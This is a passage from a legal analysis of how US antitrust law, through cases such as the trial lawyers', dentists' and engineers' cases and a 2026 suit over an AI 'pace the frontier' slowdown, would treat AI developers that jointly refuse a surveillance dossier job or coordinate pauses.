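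An agreement among the developers themselves, the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, is easier to prove when no developer would have signed its contract alone. A developer that signs alone loses 20 if the other four take the job, but if all five sign, each ends up 5 better off than if all had taken it. The developers could remove the risk of signing alone with a clause that brings each contract into force only when all five have signed, but that clause would also be strong evidence of a rim.

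In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that toy makers had agreed with one another through a retailer. Toys "R" Us had pressed them not to sell warehouse clubs the same toys it stocked. Several were willing only if their competitors did the same, and Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them.

The appeals court that covers California reached the opposite result in a 2015 case about musical instruments. Guitar makers had adopted similar rules on minimum advertised prices after pressure from Guitar Center, the largest retailer. The court upheld the dismissal of the complaint because each manufacturer had its own reason to please an important customer.

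These cases suggest that developers could safely buy the same classifier, a program that detects and blocks certain requests, if each bought it for its own reasons. The risk would rise if the supplier told each developer which rivals had switched it on. Plaintiffs are still testing when competitors' use of a shared service can count as an agreement. Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* describes a suit in which two ticket buyers allege that major US airlines kept fares high by sharing pricing information through a common data hub.

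If developers have signed an agreement, a court doesn't have to infer that one exists. Their defense would then depend on whether the restraint is reasonable, and the court might not let them argue that it is.

### Why a credible promise is also evidence

The clearest study of this problem concerns pauses. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme they called coordinated pausing. As Felstead describes it, the scheme has five steps:

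1. Developers or outside evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers analyze the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
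5. Work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to get developers to pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, contract separately with a mutual auditor, or obey a law that required pauses. Felstead finds little antitrust risk in voluntary pausing and none in obeying the law. A contract between developers carries considerable risk because it openly commits them to supply less.

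The auditor version falls in between. Each developer promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. One company's failed test therefore halts another company's work, which Felstead argues could function like a coordinated limit on output. An independent auditor with objective tests would give the developers a better argument that the agreement is reasonable, but they would still have trouble denying that it exists.

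In his later article on pauses, Felstead lists the features that would make a pause work: commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection. Each would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. A written commitment shows what the developers agreed to, and notices between them are communications among rivals. A developer that insists on checking the others is presumably relying on their promises. A penalty suggests that the developers expected to be tempted to break the agreement because pausing was against their individual interests.

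A joint refusal has the same problem, because it is hard to see how five rivals could independently adopt a penalty large enough to deter them all from accepting the dossier job. Public pressure could impose such a penalty without any agreement, but it is unlikely to when the contract is secret.

In coordinated pausing, each developer's commitment depends on what its rivals do, which suggests an agreement among them. A refusal standard can avoid this, because a developer can promise an auditor that it will never compile certain kinds of dossiers, whatever its rivals do. This makes the developers' contracts look more independent, but it also means that rivals that never sign can undercut a developer that keeps its promise.

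A promise can also become an agreement when a company carries it out. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's consent, but would presumably need that consent to assist it. Likewise, a developer can refuse work without anyone's cooperation, but it cannot easily verify a rival's refusals unless the rival gives it or an auditor access.

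### *Buist v. Anthropic*

*Buist v. Anthropic* will test whether public statements can amount to an agreement. Four paying subscribers to AI chatbots filed the lawsuit on September 18, 2026, in the federal district court for the Northern District of California, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of their competing models. The plaintiffs, who live in Florida and California according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They bring a single count under Section 1 and seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

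The case began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He also called for industry-wide coordination. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the plaintiffs base their case on the essay and the replies to it.

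| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement | Role in the plaintiffs' case |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | Coordination was taking shape |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The industry should coordinate limits on the rate of AI progress | Offer |
| September 12 | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Acceptance |
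| September 12 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Acceptance |
| September 12 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay is the right path forward | Acceptance |
| September 14 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" | Confirmation |
| September 15 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief | The company has worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Confirmation |

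Price-fixing plaintiffs usually allege a secret deal, but the *Buist* plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, as Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They do allege some private contact through a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July.

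The plaintiffs also use the companies' legal caution against them. In his essay, Amodei wrote that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. According to Stan, the plaintiffs argue that the request shows the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and that going ahead without a waiver shows they meant to coordinate.

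Companies can make an agreement through public statements. In 1990 the federal appeals court that covers California held that a jury could infer a conspiracy among oil companies partly from their public price announcements, which seemed to serve little purpose except to inform rivals. Amodei's essay, however, was plainly meant to persuade the government and the public, and executives who agree with an opinion have not necessarily promised to do anything.

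The plaintiffs' case for an agreement may be weakest on what OpenAI accepted. Altman's one specific promise on September 12 was to match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators employee-like access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. A company can give evaluators that access and still develop models as fast as it can. When Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, he was referring to "the work of providing this confidence", which sounds more like safety assurance than a slowdown. Amodei's request for a waiver could also be innocent, because he may have wanted permission before anyone agreed to anything.

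There is even less evidence against SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs quote three words from a post by Musk. The July statement and Lehane's confirmation, as Levine describes them, concern only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If Musk's post is the only evidence, the claim against SpaceXAI might not survive a motion to dismiss, even if the claims against the other three companies did.

The plaintiffs have another difficulty proving injury. They argue that subscribers pay partly for ongoing improvements, so a subscriber who pays the same price for slower improvement has in effect paid too much. They call the difference a quality-adjusted overcharge. If a subscriber pays $20 a month for a model worth 10% less than the one competition would have produced, the overcharge is $2 a month, or $6 after trebling. A million such subscribers could recover $6 million for each month of the slowdown.

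Calculating the real figure would require an estimate of how good the models would have become without the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs concede that the effect has not reached any product yet, since they date the agreement to September and companies take months to develop a model. They reply that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models, and that an injunction can prevent future harm. This argument supports an injunction more strongly than it supports damages.

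The *Buist* plaintiffs have statements that resemble an agreement but little conduct to match, unlike the phone customers in *Twombly*, who could point to plenty of parallel conduct but had little evidence of an agreement. That could change if the companies slow down. The plaintiffs would probably say that the companies were carrying out the September agreement, while each company could say it was acting alone. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation and described the steps Anthropic had taken towards them as voluntary.

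No court has ruled on any of this. When Levine updated his account on October 3, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. The court set the first case conference for December 23, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins.

### What would carry over to a joint refusal

The theory that rivals can make and accept an offer in public would apply to a joint refusal, and the evidence of an agreement could be stronger. Suppose that in February 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google had answered their employees' open letter by promising to refuse the same two uses as Anthropic. That promise would have been much more definite than "pace the frontier", and the Department of War would soon have known whether they were keeping it. A court might have inferred an agreement even if the companies had never met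 in private.

The *Buist* plaintiffs' argument about the waiver request would also apply to developers that asked an agency whether they could lawfully refuse the dossier job together, and then did so before it answered. Developers would do better to wait for the answer. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for an exemption or slowing down individually. They object to companies agreeing among themselves first.

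Developers could more plausibly claim to have acted independently when they refuse jobs than when they slow down. As Felstead notes, Anthropic has argued that pausing alone would achieve little, so if several companies slow down at once, a court may suspect that each relied on the others. By contrast, a developer can have moral or commercial reasons to refuse a job even when it expects a rival to take it. But a developer weakens its claim to independence if it campaigns for a shared standard by saying that it can refuse only if its rivals do too.

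The claim about injury would not apply if developers declined to compile dossiers on a whole population. Chatbot subscribers would lose little or nothing, so the natural plaintiff would be the customer who wanted the dossiers. That customer could point to a loss as soon as the last developer refused, without estimating how good some future model might have been. If the customer were the US government, it could itself sue for treble damages under the *Clayton Act*, which allows this when an antitrust violation injures the government's business or property.

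## Testing the agreement as a group boycott or a limit on output

If the customer proves that the five developers agreed to refuse the dossier job, it must still show that the agreement restrains trade unreasonably. It could call the agreement a group boycott, in which firms agree not to deal with someone or to deal only on set terms, or an output restriction, in which competitors agree to produce, develop or offer less. The customer would probably argue both, because either could lead a judge to apply the per se rule, and the developers would then have no chance to explain why they refused.

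Most firms that have lost group boycott or output restriction cases wanted to hurt a rival or raise a price, but developers that refuse to compile dossiers may want neither. How a judge would treat them depends largely on the exact terms of their agreement, and a single clause can make an otherwise defensible standard impossible to defend.

### How courts narrowed the rule against boycotts

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941) concerned dress manufacturers who wanted to stop rivals from copying their designs. No patent or copyright protected the designs, so the manufacturers refused to supply shops that stocked copies. Their Guild listed uncooperative shops on red cards, sent inspectors into stores and ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It also audited its members' books and fined those that sold to a red-carded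 shop. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because of threats. The boycott reduced copying of dresses in the $16.75 range by 75%, according to Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week*.

The Guild offered evidence that copying was harming manufacturers, workers, shops and customers. The FTC declined to hear much of it, and the Supreme Court found no error. The Court held that manufacturers could not have combined to police dress copying even if it had been a civil wrong in every state. It also objected that the Guild had become an "extra-governmental agency" with its own rules, tribunals and punishments.

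A refusal standard with a definition of dossiers, an inspector and set fines would look rather like the Guild's scheme. But the Guild punished shops for buying from its members' rivals, whereas developers that only turn down a job leave the customer free to take it to a developer outside the agreement.

In *Klor's, Inc. v. Broadway-Hale Stores, Inc.* (1959), a single appliance shop in San Francisco claimed that the department store next door had conspired with ten national manufacturers and their distributors to cut off the shop's supplies or sell to it only on bad terms. The defendants answered that hundreds of other dealers in the area sold the same brands. Traum's *Antitrust Laws* recounts that the trial court called the matter a "purely private quarrel" and dismissed it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that a group boycott is not acceptable merely because its victim is too small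 to matter to the economy. The customer for the dossiers could therefore cite *Klor's* against any suggestion that nobody else minded the refusal.

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court made clear that not every group boycott is unlawful per se, although *Klor's* could easily be read that way. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest had expelled a member without an explanation or a hearing. The expelled shop could still buy from the cooperative but lost its yearly rebate, about $10,000 in its last year as a member. The Court held that the per se rule did not apply to the expulsion.

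According to the Court, the boycotts it had condemned per se were generally attempts to disadvantage a competitor. The boycotters often cut off a supply, facility or market that the competitor needed, and they frequently dominated the market themselves. They also generally had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient and competitive. A boycott can be unlawful per se without all of these features, which leaves judges some discretion. In a later case described by the law firm Severson, journalists challenged the membership rules of an association whose members had better access to Hollywood stars. The journalists failed to establish a per se violation, partly because the movie companies, not the association, controlled that access.

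The five developers would not be refusing the dossier job to disadvantage a competitor, and if anything their refusal would send business to one. They could still lose an antitrust case, as a group of dentists did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Insurers had asked dentists for patients' x rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would do, and the Federation forbade its members to send them. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson, Indiana, and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette.

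The Supreme Court declined to classify the dentists' rule as a "boycott". It wrote that courts had generally reserved the per se rule for firms with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to keep them from dealing with a competitor. It still condemned the dentists' rule, and said that applying the rule of reason was not "a matter of any great difficulty". Competitors had agreed to withhold a service their customers wanted, and the agreement did nothing for competition. The FTC did not need to define a market or measure the dentists' power, because insurers in those towns had actually been unable to get the x rays for years.

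Of all the boycott cases, the dentists' case is the closest to an agreement among developers simply to refuse to compile dossiers. But the developers may be in a stronger position, because the dentists withheld information that insurers needed to judge whether treatments were worth paying for, which interfered with how the market set prices. A developer that declines to compile dossiers hides nothing about its prices or the quality of its models.

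In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the per se rule against boycotts also requires an agreement between direct competitors. Discon had removed obsolete equipment for New York's telephone company, whose purchasing affiliate switched to a more expensive competitor. Discon alleged that the affiliate passed the extra cost on to telephone customers and collected a secret rebate from the new supplier. The per se rule did not apply even to this alleged scheme, because a customer and its supplier are not direct competitors. The five developers do compete directly, so this limit would help them only if the alleged agreement was between one developer and, say, its cloud provider.

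### The trial lawyers' boycott

*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990) is the U.S. Supreme Court case most like a joint refusal to sell AI to a government. In 1983 the District of Columbia paid private lawyers $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for work out of court to defend people who could not afford a lawyer. The rates dated from 1970, and inflation had since reduced the value of $20 to about $7.80 in 1970 dollars. About 100 lawyers did most of this work and earned almost all their income from it. The mayor told their association that he sympathized but had no money for an increase.

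The lawyers agreed to take no new cases after September 6 unless the District raised their fees. They wanted $55 for work in court and $45 for work out of court. About 90% of the regulars stopped taking cases, and few other lawyers would replace them. Within ten days, leading figures in the city's justice system believed it was close to collapse. The mayor offered to support an immediate rise to $35 and the full amount later. The city council approved the $35 rate on September 20, and the lawyers went back to work the next day.

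The FTC accused the lawyers' association of fixing prices and running a boycott. An FTC administrative judge found that the lawyers had done what the FTC alleged, but he wanted to dismiss the case because he saw "no harm done". The commissioners disagreed because the District would have to spend an extra $4 million to $5 million a year. An appeals court then told the FTC to prove that the lawyers had market power, because their boycott was partly a political statement.

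The Supreme Court reversed, and its reasoning is discouraging for boycotters with good motives. It was willing to assume that the lawyers' cause was worthwhile, that the old rates were unreasonably low and that higher fees had improved representation for poor defendants. But it held that none of this mattered, because sellers who jointly restrict supply to get a higher price are fixing prices. The Court applied the per se rule by six votes to three. It compared the rule to a ban on stunt flying over crowded areas, which the authorities can enforce against a skilled pilot without proving that the flight was dangerous.

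All nine justices rejected two other arguments that AI developers might try. The lawyers first argued that they had been lobbying. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may jointly campaign for a law even if they want it to harm their rivals. The Supreme Court answered that the restraint on trade in *Noerr* would have come from the law itself, while the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to get a law. The five developers may therefore jointly ask Congress to ban population-wide dossiers, but *Noerr* does not protect them if they pressure Congress by jointly stopping work on such dossiers.

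The lawyers also said they were defending their clients' constitutional right to counsel. The Court replied that if this excused them, government contractors in nearly every field could escape antitrust law by citing "their own theory of the government's obligations". Developers would face the same objection if they jointly refused surveillance work because they considered it unconstitutional.

The three dissenters on the per se question thought boycotts of a government were different from other boycotts. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, argued that the lawyers may have succeeded by winning public sympathy rather than by creating a shortage, so he wanted proof of market power. Justice Blackmun doubted that the lawyers had any, because the city could have ordered them to work for nothing. The 2026 dispute suggests that this reasoning may not carry over to AI, because the Department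 of War could punish Anthropic for refusing but had to find other vendors to do the work.

The most helpful passage for developers is a footnote responding to Brennan, who had listed several group boycotts to which the Court did not apply the per se rule. The majority replied that none of them had involved prices, and emphasized that the lawyers' boycott was "also a horizontal price-fixing arrangement". Without a demand for higher fees, the lawyers might have been able to defend themselves under the rule of reason.

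### Refusals that ask for no money

The Constitution does protect some boycotts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), Black citizens of a Mississippi county had stopped buying from white merchants to demand equal treatment, and the merchants sued for their losses. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. The trial lawyers claimed the same protection, but the Court refused it because the Mississippi boycotters had "sought no special advantage for themselves", while the lawyers wanted to be paid more. The Court added that *Claiborne Hardware* does not protect competitors who "stand to profit financially from a lessening of competition in the boycotted market".

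Refusing the dossier job together leaves each of the five developers 5 better off than accepting it together, and the customer's lawyers would call that a financial advantage. The developers could answer that they gain by keeping the public's trust, not by charging more, since they give up the entire fee of 100.

The five developers would have a stronger claim to be running a political boycott if the job were profitable even when all of them accepted it, because a court could more easily see the refusal as a sacrifice for a principle. That claim gets weaker as a standard makes more commercial sense for its signatories.

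Even developers that lose money by refusing would differ from the boycotters in *Claiborne Hardware*, who were customers defending their own rights. Developers are sellers, and the rights at stake belong to the people in the dossiers, much as the right to counsel belonged to the lawyers' clients. In another 1982 case, *Longshoremen v. Allied International*, dockworkers had refused to handle Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. They asked for nothing for themselves, but the Supreme Court held that they had broken labor law and that the First Amendment did not protect them.

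A refusal without a demand for money is therefore probably not automatically illegal, because it lacks the price fixing in the trial lawyers' boycott. It is probably not protected either, because the developers are too unlike the citizens who boycotted in Mississippi. If so, a judge would apply the rule of reason, as in the dentists' case. The Supreme Court has not decided how to treat such a refusal.

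Developers can weaken this position by making demands, even if they don't ask for money. In the trial lawyers' case, the Court quoted an earlier warning about boycotts meant to extract higher prices "or other economic advantages" from the government. If the five developers refused the dossiers until the customer promised them longer contracts or accepted liability for their models' mistakes, they would be bargaining for better business terms. An unconditional refusal is safer because the customer cannot end it by giving the developers anything.

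### Does refusing one use reduce output?

The customer's other charge is that the developers have agreed to produce less. The leading case is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sports, limited how often a college's football team could appear on television, and two universities sued. The Supreme Court struck down the limits but did not apply the per se rule. It later explained that, despite the obvious limit on output, it had not applied the rule because college football can't exist unless colleges agree on some restraints. In the dentists' case, the Court quoted the NCAA ruling that a "naked restriction on price or output" needs a competitive justification even without proof of market power.

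AI developers could not use the colleges' argument for avoiding the per se rule, because each can build and sell a model without any agreement with its rivals. They would have to argue instead that refusing one kind of work does not limit output in the relevant sense.

O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, made such an argument about a promise among AI engineers not to build unsafe AI. Courts worry about limits on output because producers can charge more when there is less to buy. Producers who agree to sell half as many dossiers, for example, can charge more for each. O'Keefe reasoned that producers do not raise a product's price for their own benefit if they make none of it. Producers who agree to sell no dossiers earn nothing from them.

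The argument is good but incomplete, because the same paper also lists a joint refusal to produce certain products among the boycotts that are usually illegal per se. O'Keefe claimed only that there was a respectable case for applying the rule of reason, not that developers would win under it.

The argument is also weaker if the developers sell a substitute. Suppose they refuse to compile dossiers but sell a tool that lets the customer's staff look up one person at a time. Without dossiers, the customer needs more of these searches, and the price of the tool rises from 60 to 90. The developers would then profit from their refusal, as sellers who agree to limit output ordinarily do. An email showing that a signatory expected this gain could be used as evidence against it.

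Much also depends on how a court defines the market. Suppose the customer would have spent 100 units on the dossiers and 200 on harmless work, and the five developers sell 10,000 units' worth of AI services a year in total. Depending on the definition, the refusal removes 1% of the developers' total sales, a third of what this customer wanted to buy, or all of the dossiers. The developers would prefer the first measure, especially if they quickly sold the idle computing power to someone else.

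The trial lawyers' case supports a narrower measure of output. The Supreme Court called the lawyers' agreement a restraint on output because they had withheld a particular service from the only customer for it, even though they remained free to represent paying clients and finish their existing cases. But most of those lawyers did hardly any other work, while dossiers would be a tiny part of an AI developer's business. The Supreme Court has not decided whether competitors limit output by refusing one use of a general-purpose product.

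Felstead puts output restrictions first among the antitrust concerns about cooperation between AI developers. The concern is greater for a pause or slowdown, which affects every customer, than for a refusal standard, which affects only those who want the refused work.

Showing that the agreement does not limit output might do little to help the developers. The dentists had not reduced the amount of dental treatment either, but the Supreme Court held that a refusal to compete over the package of services harms the market just as a refusal to compete on price does.

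### Five clauses for the dossier job

The five developers could promise one another quite different things to prevent anyone from compiling the dossiers. The table compares five possible clauses.

| Clause | Closest case | Likely treatment | What the Supreme Court has not decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signatory compiles dossiers for anyone | The dentists | Rule of reason, possibly a quick look | Whether refusing one use limits output |
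| No signatory sells anything to a named customer | The trial lawyers, without the fee demand | Probably the rule of reason, with a weaker defense | Whether the per se rule covers such a refusal when nobody asks for money |
| No signatory sells to customers who also use an outsider | The dress manufacturers | Per se unlawful | Little |
| Signatories cut off an outsider's computing power or model access | *Klor's* | Per se unlawful if the outsider needs the input to compete | Which AI inputs are necessary to compete |
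| Signatories fix the price of permitted exceptions | The trial lawyers | Per se unlawful | Little on price, more on other terms |

**Refusing the task for everyone.** Under this clause, no signatory would profile more than 10,000 people for any customer. The clause doesn't single out any buyer or deny anything to an outsider, so it lacks the main features of the boycotts in the per se cases. A customer could still compare it to the dentists' rule and ask a court for quick-look review.

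The developers' best reply is that their rule is a product standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), which O'Keefe discusses, the Supreme Court said that any agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make certain products. Most lower courts nevertheless applied the rule of reason to private standards. The Court saw value in safety standards based on objective expert judgment and set through a process free of members' commercial bias. That reasoning would give little help to five developers that wrote their rule at a private dinner. They would also need to justify the rule on competitive grounds, and safety alone may not qualify.

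The customer's evidence would improve as the standard became more effective. If the customer had asked every capable developer and all had refused, it might not need to define a market, just as the FTC did not need to in the dentists' case. If an outsider did the job for 130 instead of 100, the customer would have lost only 30, or 90 after trebling, and would find it harder to show that the agreement had harmed competition. A standard is therefore easier to defend when customers can turn to outsiders, though it also does less good.

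**Refusing a named customer.** Suppose the developers instead agree to sell nothing to the agency that wants the dossiers. The agency then loses the 200 units of harmless work as well as the dossiers. If it does not compete with any of the developers, the dentists' case suggests that the rule of reason applies. But the developers would struggle to justify the wider refusal, because translating the agency's documents does not create a record of anyone's movements.

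The risk of per se treatment is also higher than for a refusal of the task. The developers would find it harder to distinguish themselves from the trial lawyers, who also withheld their services from one government. Officials might say the developers were really holding out for a better contract. If the named customer were instead a data company with its own competing AI model, the agreement would be a boycott of a rival, and the per se rule would probably apply. Enforcers have recently attacked joint refusals by advertisers and financial firms.

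**Refusing customers who also use an outsider.** This clause might appeal to developers worried about leakage. A customer that gave the dossier job to an outsider would lose access to the harmless work it buys from all five signatories, and might decide that the dossiers weren't worth that loss. The dress manufacturers used the same method. They sold more than 60% of women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 and above, so most shops could not do without them. A standard broad enough to prevent undercutting would probably give its signatories at least as much power over customers.

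The developers could not defend this clause by proving that dossiers are harmful, just as the Guild could not defend itself by proving that copying was wrong. The Clayton Act provision that the Supreme Court applied to the Guild might not cover the developers, since it applies to goods and AI is usually sold as a service. But the Court also found that the Guild had violated the policy of the Sherman Act, which covers services too. A single developer that put an exclusivity clause in its own contracts would be in a much better position because, as the Court explained in *Business Electronics v. Sharp* (1988), restraints between a seller and its customers that do not concern price are not unlawful per se.

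Some AI developers also rent out computing power, and others sell access to models that smaller companies build on. If the signatories agreed to deny both to an outsider that accepts the dossier job, they would disadvantage a competitor by cutting off its supplies. A court would probably apply the per se rule if the outsider could not compete without those supplies. If the outsider could rent similar computers elsewhere for slightly more, it would be much like the stationery shop that lost its rebate, and the court would be more likely to apply the rule of reason.

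Signatories might have a second grievance against the outsider, for instance that it had built its model by distilling theirs. The dress manufacturers made a similar complaint about copying. Each developer can ban a distiller from its own service, but the wrongfulness of the copying would not be enough to defend a joint blacklist. A cloud provider that dropped the outsider under a contract with just one developer could rely on *NYNEX*, unless the provider also built competing models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do.

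A sensible standard would make exceptions for some large searches, perhaps to trace people missing after an earthquake. If competition would set the price of such a search at 40 and the signatories agree to charge at least 60, they are fixing prices and could face criminal charges. They could not defend the agreement by showing that 60 is a reasonable price or that they give the extra 20 to charity. Agreeing on payment terms carries the same risk. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), the Supreme Court held that beer wholesalers had broken the per se rule by agreeing to stop giving retailers credit. Assigning all the exceptions to one signatory would also be risky, because Felstead lists market allocation as a separate antitrust concern.

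Conditions unrelated to price, such as a court order or the deletion of the records after 90 days, are easier to defend but still carry some risk. In *Paramount Famous Lasky v. United States* (1930), film distributors had agreed to deal with cinemas only under a standard contract that required arbitration, and the Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful. Today a judge would probably examine such conditions under the rule of reason and ask whether each was related to the harm. The dress manufacturers' Guild also regulated discounts and the dates of special sales, which had no obvious connection with copying. Developers would do better to agree only on when a search is permissible, and leave each signatory to decide whether to offer it and what to charge.

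## Defending the agreement on safety grounds

If the five developers agree only that none of them will compile dossiers for anyone, a judge would probably apply the rule of reason and let them explain why they refused. But judges don't accept every good reason. The developers probably refused because dossiers harm the people in them, and a judge may not count that harm.

### How the burden of proof moves

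Courts usually apply the rule of reason in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants must then show that it also benefits competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit while restricting competition less.

The customer who wanted the dossiers might show that all five developers refused and that an outsider then charged 130 instead of 100. The developers might answer that their refusal keeps other customers willing to buy AI services. The customer could reply that, without any agreement, each developer could have published its own policy and let buyers choose.

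The customer can't win just by proposing a slightly milder rule. The law firm Alston & Bird (2021) noted that the Supreme Court does not treat the three steps as a "rote checklist" or require businesses to use "anything like the least restrictive means". If the customer cannot point to a realistic alternative, many courts then weigh the harm against the benefit. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California held that judges there must do so.

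### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

The rule that the benefit must be to competition comes mainly from the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers. Its code of ethics forbade members to give clients any price information that would let the clients compare engineers before choosing one. Clients were supposed to choose on background and reputation, then negotiate the fee. If a client insisted on bids, the engineer had to try to change the procedure and withdraw if that failed, so in effect the engineers had agreed to refuse any job that a client insisted on putting out to bid.

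The government sued in 1972, and the Society defended the ban on safety grounds. It argued that bidding would push engineers to offer the lowest possible fee. They would then cut back on careful testing and calculation, which are expensive, and clients would get wasteful or dangerous structures. The trial court made no finding on whether bidding had ever led to bad engineering, because it thought the answer could not matter. The Supreme Court agreed and ruled against the Society, so no court decided whether the safety argument was true.

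The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason does not allow every reasonable argument for a restraint. Judges may consider only how an agreement affects competition, because Congress has already decided that competition is good policy. The Society's defense also supported the government's case, since its ban on competitive bidding could protect the public only by keeping fees higher. The Court called the defense "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all injure people, and the Court said an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

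The Society also pointed out that Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers much as the Society recommended. The Court replied that when one buyer decides not to seek lower prices, sellers may not impose that decision on all other buyers. Developers could expect the same answer if they defended their standard by citing agencies that had given up population-wide dossiers.

The decision is awkward for a shared refusal standard because the usual argument for such a standard is that competition leads developers to accept harmful work. This argument describes undercutting well, but in court it would sound like a claim that competition itself is dangerous. O'Keefe noticed that the engineers' defense closely resembles the argument that AI companies racing one another will neglect safety. Felstead cites the case as a reason to doubt that a court would accept safety as a justification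 for a pause.

The developers could argue that they would still compete on price for everything except the dossiers, while the engineers suppressed price comparison on nearly every job. They could add that they would earn no fees from dossiers they refused to compile, whereas the engineers' defense depended on higher fees.

The Court left some room for ethical rules, which it said may "regulate and promote" competition. The Society could still ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was unlawful because it was far too broad, but did not want to rule out defenses based on benefits other than more competition. He noted that minimum competence standards for doctors may reduce their number.

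The court order ended the ban and also forbade the Society to state officially that competitive bidding is unethical. Chief Justice Burger dissented from the second part on free speech grounds. Developers that lost a similar case might have to stop jointly refusing the dossiers and also stop jointly condemning them.

### Student aid, dental advertising and college athletes

MIT came closer than the engineers to winning on social grounds. In 1958, it and the eight Ivy League universities agreed to base financial aid only on need. They used a common formula, which generally produced less aid than the federal one, and met every April to agree on how much the family of any student admitted to more than one of the schools should pay. The Justice Department sued in 1991. The other eight settled, but MIT went to trial and lost.

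The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *U.S. v. Brown University* (1993). It held that the trial judge had not adequately considered MIT's "procompetitive and social welfare justifications", and sent the case back for a full analysis under the rule of reason.

Developers could quote that phrase, but the same court limited its meaning. Rooney and Fleming (2019), in *Assessing Qualitative Justifications Under Taft's Rule of Reason*, point out that the court said social welfare alone cannot justify a restraint, and that a financial motive would make a public-interest defense suspect. The benefits the court wanted the trial judge to consider included two benefits to customers, a better education and a wider choice of colleges for students who needed aid.

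In *United States v. Brown University*, the third judge, Weis, would have ruled for MIT outright. He considered student aid charity, which the Sherman Act does not cover, and compared the universities to two philanthropists who agree on which needy people each will feed. AI developers could hardly use this argument, because turning down paid work is a commercial decision even if the motive is moral. MIT settled later in 1993 (Austin 2006, *Ivy League Price-Fixing*), so no court finished weighing the benefits of its agreement.

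In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), a dentists' association had restricted its members' advertisements about discounts and the quality of care. An appeals court condemned the restrictions after a quick-look analysis, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling five to four. It reasoned that patients find it hard to check a dentist's claims, so limits on misleading advertisements might inform patients better and strengthen competition among dentists. The Court also doubted that the restrictions had reduced output, since dentists sell treatment, not advertising. It required only a fuller inquiry, but the appeals court then found that the FTC had not proved any harm.

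In *NCAA v. Alston*, athletes challenged limits on what colleges could give them. Hovenkamp's *Alston Antitrust Case* (2021) recounts that the trial court found the colleges had used their power as buyers to "cap artificially the compensation offered to recruits". The NCAA asked for lenient treatment because its members are educational institutions. The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) unanimously applied the ordinary rule of reason instead and left any immunity to Congress. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*, the Court had consistently refused to treat "uniquely important social objectives" as grounds for exempting a restraint.

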